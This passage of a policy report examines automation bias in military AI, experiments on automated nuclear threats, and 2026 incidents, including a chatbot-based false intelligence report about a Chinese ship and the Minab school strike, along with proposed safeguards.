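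*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

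In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they already knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. This rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more aware of its limits.

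That interpretation is plausible, but the AI was sometimes right, so the 25% includes people who sensibly accepted a correction. The figure for the most knowledgeable participants is also based on only the 25 people who answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Participants were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised that likelihood by a little under two points. People who had got every practice round wrong followed AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right. An officer facing an unfamiliar kind of attack would have a hard task and little reason for self-confidence, and both would make the officer more likely to rely on the machine.

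### Cadets compared with the public

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main comparison used only the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, because participants could check the advice for themselves in those rounds.

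| Share of all such cases | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include cases of both right and wrong advice, so they make automation bias look rarer than it was. The researchers estimate, after adjustment, that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. A rough calculation from the two sets of figures suggests that both groups rejected between 80% and 90% of the correct advice that contradicted them. Both groups therefore made many more errors because they were reluctant to change their minds than because they trusted the AI.

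Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had been tested extensively. But the groups differed in more than training. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The public survey also took place three years earlier and in several countries. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores and attitudes to AI, but they do not claim to have proved that training caused it.

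Participants in both groups gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made automation bias less likely because switching to the AI's answer meant admitting a mistake. An officer who first learns of an attack from an AI's summary has no earlier judgement to defend. Warning centres could have officers record what the sensors show before they read the AI's assessment, but officers may not have time for this during a missile attack.

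The experiment also covers only mistakes people make when a machine gives advice. Automation bias includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not test this, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. This kind of failure may be the greater danger in surveillance, since a crew that relies on software to raise every alarm could miss an attack the software did not recognise.

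A more reliable machine will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People check less when they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose a program makes ten errors a year and its operators catch 90% of them, so that one gets through. If a better program makes only four errors but its operators catch just half, two get through. (The figures are again invented.)

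### Threats to let a machine launch

In these experiments, the surveillance information goes to a person. A government could instead connect its sensors directly to its weapons and announce that it had done so. Schelling suggested that a threat can become more believable if whoever makes it gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable in this way.

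In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack. The researchers gave these scenarios to two samples of the British public and to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

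| Question | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no difference, about 39% for both threats |
| Support for using force despite the threat | lower | no clear difference | about 9 points lower |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

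In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under Putin's control. The second study removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, and the effect on support for using force was no longer statistically significant.

The results from MPs are harder to explain, because they thought the two threats equally likely to lead to nuclear use but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a commentary for War on the Rocks, reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to give way. The MPs were more willing to give way, but they did not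 find the automated threat more credible.

Making the threat explicit probably mattered more than automating it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first study, 35% of participants thought that defying an initial, vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons would probably lead to nuclear use. After an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, 56% thought so. A leader could therefore gain much of the benefit of an automated threat by making an explicit one, without giving a machine any control.

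Participants in the experiment also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on, which removed a doubt that would matter in a real crisis. A real government would have to prove this to its rival without revealing how the system worked, and the rival might suspect that someone could still turn it off. Proving it would probably be easier for a state that has built such systems before, as Russia has.

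Even a small advantage in bargaining could tempt a leader who underestimates the risk of false alarms. If the sensors had a 1% chance each day of wrongly detecting an attack, an automatic system left on for a 30-day crisis would have about a 26% chance of launching by mistake. The public samples recognised this danger more clearly than the MPs. Fear of an accident can also make the threat more effective, so a government could benefit from giving up control even though this endangers everyone.

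### Players, duty officers and leaders

The clearest finding across the games and experiments is that small changes in presentation can alter decisions. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, a news story changed the discussion in the 2019 exercises, and one of Schwartz and Horowitz's results weakened when they removed a sentence about a computer's role. Designers of warning displays should therefore test different wordings and layouts as carefully as they test the software's accuracy.

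People in these studies also trusted machines less than many critics of automation expect. The policy teams assumed that new equipment might fail, and most participants in the aircraft task kept their own answers when an AI disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a computer recommends. It is much weaker evidence that they would resist a false alarm, because participants risked nothing by keeping their first answer in the aircraft task, while ignoring a warning of attack could lead to millions of deaths.

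Duty officers differ from the participants in ways that could improve or worsen their judgement. They train for long periods on one system, have seen many harmless alarms, and can ask colleagues at another command post. Petrov, for example, knew enough about his satellites to distrust them. But officers also work under orders and checklists, and may be punished for departing from them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures could make soldiers rely too much on AI even if each soldier had good judgement, and suggest studying teams to test this.

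National leaders may resemble ordinary participants more closely than duty officers do, because officers assess alarms throughout their careers, while a president may never have received a serious warning before having to decide how to respond to one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which the effects on political elites and the public went in the same direction in more than 98% of cases and were of similar size in almost 90%. But other studies have found large differences between elites and the public in their support for using nuclear weapons, and the MPs' answers about accidents also differed from the public's.

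More realistic experiments would help. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt have used virtual reality to put participants in the place of an American president who hears that missiles are approaching and has only minutes to respond. Virtual reality can recreate the time pressure and the voices of advisers, which a written questionnaire cannot, but participants still do not bear responsibility for the result. They also expect an attack because they have volunteered to experience a nuclear crisis, whereas a president woken at night does not.

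Armed forces could study their own crews more directly during routine training by adding wrong AI assessments to some simulated alarms, removing correct ones from others, and counting how often crews noticed. This would measure both kinds of automation bias in the people who do the job, on the equipment they use. Governments would have good reason to keep the results secret, because a rival could learn from them which false signals their officers were most likely to believe.

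## AI surveillance in military use since 2023

Most of the public evidence on recent military AI comes from conventional war. The known AI projects in missile warning are still planned or unfinished, so they have no operating record to compare with the alarms of 1979 and 1983. Reporting on the 2026 war between the United States and Iran describes AI that armed forces already use, as well as two serious failures: a false report about a Chinese ship and a strike on an Iranian school.

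### Missile warning in service and on paper

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American warning systems as semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results. In January 2024, Northrop was still developing a machine-learning filter for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi still treated the filter's success as uncertain in November 2026, so the company's figure of an 80% cut in false missile tracks is a forecast about its own product.

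The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026 for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine satellite images, radar, live video and secret intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. It would have to display new data within five seconds, and ideally within two. It would also attribute events to particular actors, predict threats and give each alert a confidence score.

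Some of the requirements would help with problems that older systems had. The software must show where its data came from, so an officer could see that two alerts relied on the same satellite. Companies must also document their training data so the government can evaluate it. The confidence scores could still mislead, as in 1979, when a radar gave high confidence to an object that was only falling out of orbit.

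The alerts could go to other machines as well as to people. The unit wants software that can run with an analyst approving each step, with a person only supervising, or automatically. The unit does not say which actions the software could start without approval.

A few seconds would make little difference to a president, who could gain at most three minutes from faster software, but they matter more to crews who shoot down missiles. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) notes that interceptors are scarce and expensive, so crews have to decide quickly where to use them.

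The Space Force's Space Systems Command signed 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 to develop interceptors that would be based in orbit. It plans to integrate them with AI and demonstrate them by 2028. Some would hit a missile while its motors were still burning, which takes about three to five minutes for an ICBM. On Blair's timetable, the warning teams give their first confidence report after four minutes, so people would have to decide much faster than they do now or let software decide. Firing an interceptor in response to a false alarm would be far less serious than firing a nuclear missile, but Russia might mistake it for an attack on its satellites.

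| System | Status in late 2026 | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Current American missile warning | In service | Interpret the data and assess the threat |
| Northrop's filter for false tracks | In development in 2024, with no later status reported | Assess the tracks that remain |
| Defense Innovation Unit's combined threat picture | Proposals requested | Approve, supervise or possibly neither |
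| Interceptors in orbit | Demonstration planned by 2028 | Not yet clear |
| Maven Smart System, for finding targets | In service | Review and approve targets |

Much less is public about AI in Russian and Chinese missile warning. Russia is modernising its warning network, but it is unclear how far this involves machine learning. There is better evidence that Chinese companies use AI to track American forces.

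The company MizarVision used AI to label recent satellite images of American bases and equipment and shared them online, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Attacks on some of those bases reportedly followed. The sequence of events doesn't show that the images caused the attacks, because Iran already knew where the large bases were, but the images could have shown which aircraft were there. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that the United States asked for satellite images to stop being distributed.

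Another Chinese firm, Jing'an, said it had tracked more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements between late January and early February 2026. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but were still concerned about their rise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the firm's figures are even roughly right, anyone could follow part of the American build-up weeks before the attack on Iran. The war began even though the build-up had not stayed secret, much as in Ukraine in 2022.

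### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, reports that the analyst put this intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard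 intelligence report, and circulated it.

Commanders treated the document like any other intelligence report. All four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that the analyst had used AI, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage.

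The chatbot first misinterpreted the cargo, and the analyst then failed to catch the error, though nobody has said publicly how hard that would have been. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Mistaking an industrial part for a similar nuclear one would have been a more understandable error than inventing the cargo.

The second use of AI made the error harder for others to notice because it made a chatbot's guess look like a finished assessment without adding any evidence. A commander who read the report could not tell how much came from the manifest and how much from the chatbot. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before using it in operations, so nothing ensured that anyone checked the report before it circulated.

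The last check worked, but it came very late, and the public accounts don't explain what prompted it. A review required before every boarding would be a working safeguard, though one with little time to spare, but if the check happened only because one officer had doubts, a similar report might get through next time. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is also unknown which checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

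CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before but did not say how many. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its own AI service, and sent it tens of millions of prompts within five months. If, for example, they sent 30 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report that reached commanders, that would be 30 false reports in five months. It is unclear whether the analyst used this service or a commercial chatbot.

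One source said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required several more mistakes. Chinese leaders would have had to respond to the boarding with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating after the search showed that the cargo was harmless.

An earlier case shows that people can make such a mistake without a chatbot, and suggests that it can end without fighting. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, Saudi inspectors searched the ship with American advisers present and found none. China protested angrily but did not retaliate with force. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two governments had weeks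 to arrange a search that both accepted, while the 2026 plan involved an armed boarding during a war. China's navy is also much stronger now.

The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official confirmation or denial seems to have followed. The story is plausible and detailed, but it rests on CNN's sources alone, because the other news outlets repeat its reporting.

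### Finding targets in Iran

The main American system for finding targets in Iran was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, rank them, suggest which unit should attack and with what weapon, and draw up a new list after reviewing the damage. From late 2024 it included Anthropic's language model Claude, which scanned and summarised documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to other companies.

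American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That averages about one every 90 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. Checking each of the first day's targets for an hour would have taken more than 1,000 hours of staff time. Staff could have done much of this work before the war, because the military keeps lists of fixed targets for years.

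Targeting uses much of the same technology as early warning, so similar errors can affect both. In the war in Iran, commanders used the time that AI saved to attack more targets sooner. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Investigators have found older and simpler errors, although many people blamed AI soon after the strike.

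The school's site was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that the school became physically separate from the base between 2013 and 2016. *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's games. Yet the American military's main target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

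An American analyst had noticed the changes in satellite imagery of the school in 2019, seven years before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. The surveillance had worked, but the information never reached the people who chose the targets.

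The military's preliminary inquiry blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they appear because several rely on unnamed officials close to the same inquiry. The satellite images are better evidence because they come from outside the inquiry. Together, the accounts and images make a strong case that outdated data was a main cause.

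The evidence about AI is weaker and has changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, likewise blamed the people who built the target list. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base, however, was a fixed target that planners had probably listed long before the war.

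In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators considered excessive reliance on AI one of several causes of the strike. Maven processed the site under its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

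These accounts can all be right. No public evidence shows that AI mistook an image of the school for a base. Maven seems to have passed on a human error quickly, while people who trusted it checked less. In this form of automation bias, people miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. AI was probably a contributing cause, but it is impossible to say how important it was until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

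Other checks could have stopped the strike. Military doctrine includes an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Central Command had reportedly cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The United States chose when to begin the war, so its commanders could have taken more time to review the planned targets. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

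Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Tests by the company Vals in November 2026 support only part of this argument. Vals gave AI models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. When told that the images came from a video game, it marked the school in 72% of trials.

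Vals used a simplified task, and its tests do not show that any of these models played a part in the real strike. They do suggest that recent images alone aren't enough for a model to identify targets reliably. A model asked to find targets may report them even where there are none, much as KGB officers did when ordered to look for signs of attack. Software that checked maps and business listings to see whether a listed target might be a school would have had a better chance of identifying one.

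Palantir has since added a similar feature to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that one unnamed person told Bloomberg the feature had already found some anomalies. Nobody has said how many, or whether any would have led to another mistaken strike.

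In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, while advisers to the defence secretary intended to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The results were still unpublished about nine months after the strike, according to a Newsweek analysis summarised in AhlulBayt News Agency's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran*.

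### Evidence of benefits

The public learns about failures like these through leaks and inquiries, and usually hears about successes from the people who make or use the systems, so the evidence on both is biased. An attack that AI helped prevent might stay secret for years.

The most impressive claim of early warning comes from Rhombus Power, an American vendor. According to Fortune (2024), the company says its AI predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. It also says it warns unnamed government customers of imminent North Korean missile launches. One correct forecast is weak evidence without a list of the company's other forecasts. American intelligence agencies were worried about the Russian build-up at about the same time, so it is unclear how much the AI added.

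There is better evidence that automated surveillance can detect attacks already under way. Ukraine has placed cheap microphones around the country to listen for Russian attack drones. Computers recognise the engine noise, combine the reports into tracks and send them to teams with guns. General James Hecker, who then commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said in 2024 that Ukraine had almost 10,000 of these sensors, and that gun crews had used them to shoot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack. These figures come from a military source, and the result of one attack may not be typical. But the network is a clear example of automated surveillance that protects people without helping anyone strike first.

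Detecting attack drones is much easier than detecting a surprise nuclear attack. Russia sends drones so often that engineers have plenty of real examples, which nuclear warning lacks, and crews soon learn which alarms to trust. The drones are slow and loud, and a team that responds to a false alarm wastes little more than time, whereas responding to a false nuclear warning could start a war.

How well software finds equipment on the ground is harder to assess. In 2024 Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that its Avengers software was detecting some 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. Without a count of mistakes and misses, that figure is weak evidence of the software's accuracy. Air Force Times reported 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, so the comparison probably understates what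 current software can do.

The best-supported benefit is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had helped his staff search huge amounts of data in seconds, and the pace of the attacks on Iran is consistent with this. But the Brennan Center notes that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested. Companies building AI for missile defence make similar promises. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026), for example, presents AI as a way to help operators who have too much information to absorb. This is a reasonable aim, but the company has a commercial interest in promoting the AI it sells.

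### Safeguards

Governments have agreed on very little so far. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The statement with China is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It also doesn't define human control or cover the software leaders use to judge whether they are under attack.

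A president could follow the statement fully and still order a launch because of an AI's mistake. The statement would rule out a system that launched automatically, such as the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, but it would have made no difference in the cases of the Chinese ship and Minab, because people made the final decisions in both.

Fail-safe reviews are regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that every nuclear-armed state should conduct one that takes account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but AI weakens both assumptions. The reviews should also cover intelligence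 analysis and targeting, because these influence what leaders believe in a crisis.

Such a review could have revealed before the war that the military had no common rule for checking AI-written reports, or that analysts' notes did not reach the target database. A narrower review, limited to nuclear weapons and their command systems, would probably have missed both problems. Even the broader review would have prevented either error only if someone had then fixed the problem. In 2020, six years before the strike on Minab, GAO had already reported long-standing faults in the target database.

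Horowitz's proposed agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems would help later, after one country's machine has done something that alarms another. It might not cover the Chinese ship, because the boarding party was human and the error was in an intelligence report. If it did cover the ship, the United States could have used it to ask China about the cargo. China would have denied carrying nuclear components whether or not it was, but it could have offered an inspection, as it did in 1993. After a mistaken boarding, an agreed channel would have helped the two governments explain themselves.

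| Safeguard | Chinese ship | Minab | A false missile warning from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | No effect | No effect | Prevents an automatic launch but doesn't correct the warning |
| Fail-safe review | Could have exposed the lack of checks, if it covered intelligence analysis | Could have exposed the unconnected databases, if it covered conventional targeting | Could find weaknesses in advance |
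| Agreement on incidents | Might have helped arrange an inspection or limit the damage | No effect, since the two countries were at war | Could help leaders ask about an alarm, if it covered missile warning |

Ordinary office rules would have been more likely to catch both errors. The military could require authors to mark where they used AI in a report and include the original evidence, and require a second person to read that evidence before forces move. In the ship case, this person would have compared the manifest with the chatbot's conclusion before any aircraft took off. For Minab, commanders could have made the optional verification compulsory and required a recent image of every fixed target. With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, they would then have had to start later or shorten the list.

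Members of Congress are trying to make the military's findings public. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for the report's release. Neither bill would reveal what happened with the Chinese ship, and the Pentagon has not announced any investigation into it.
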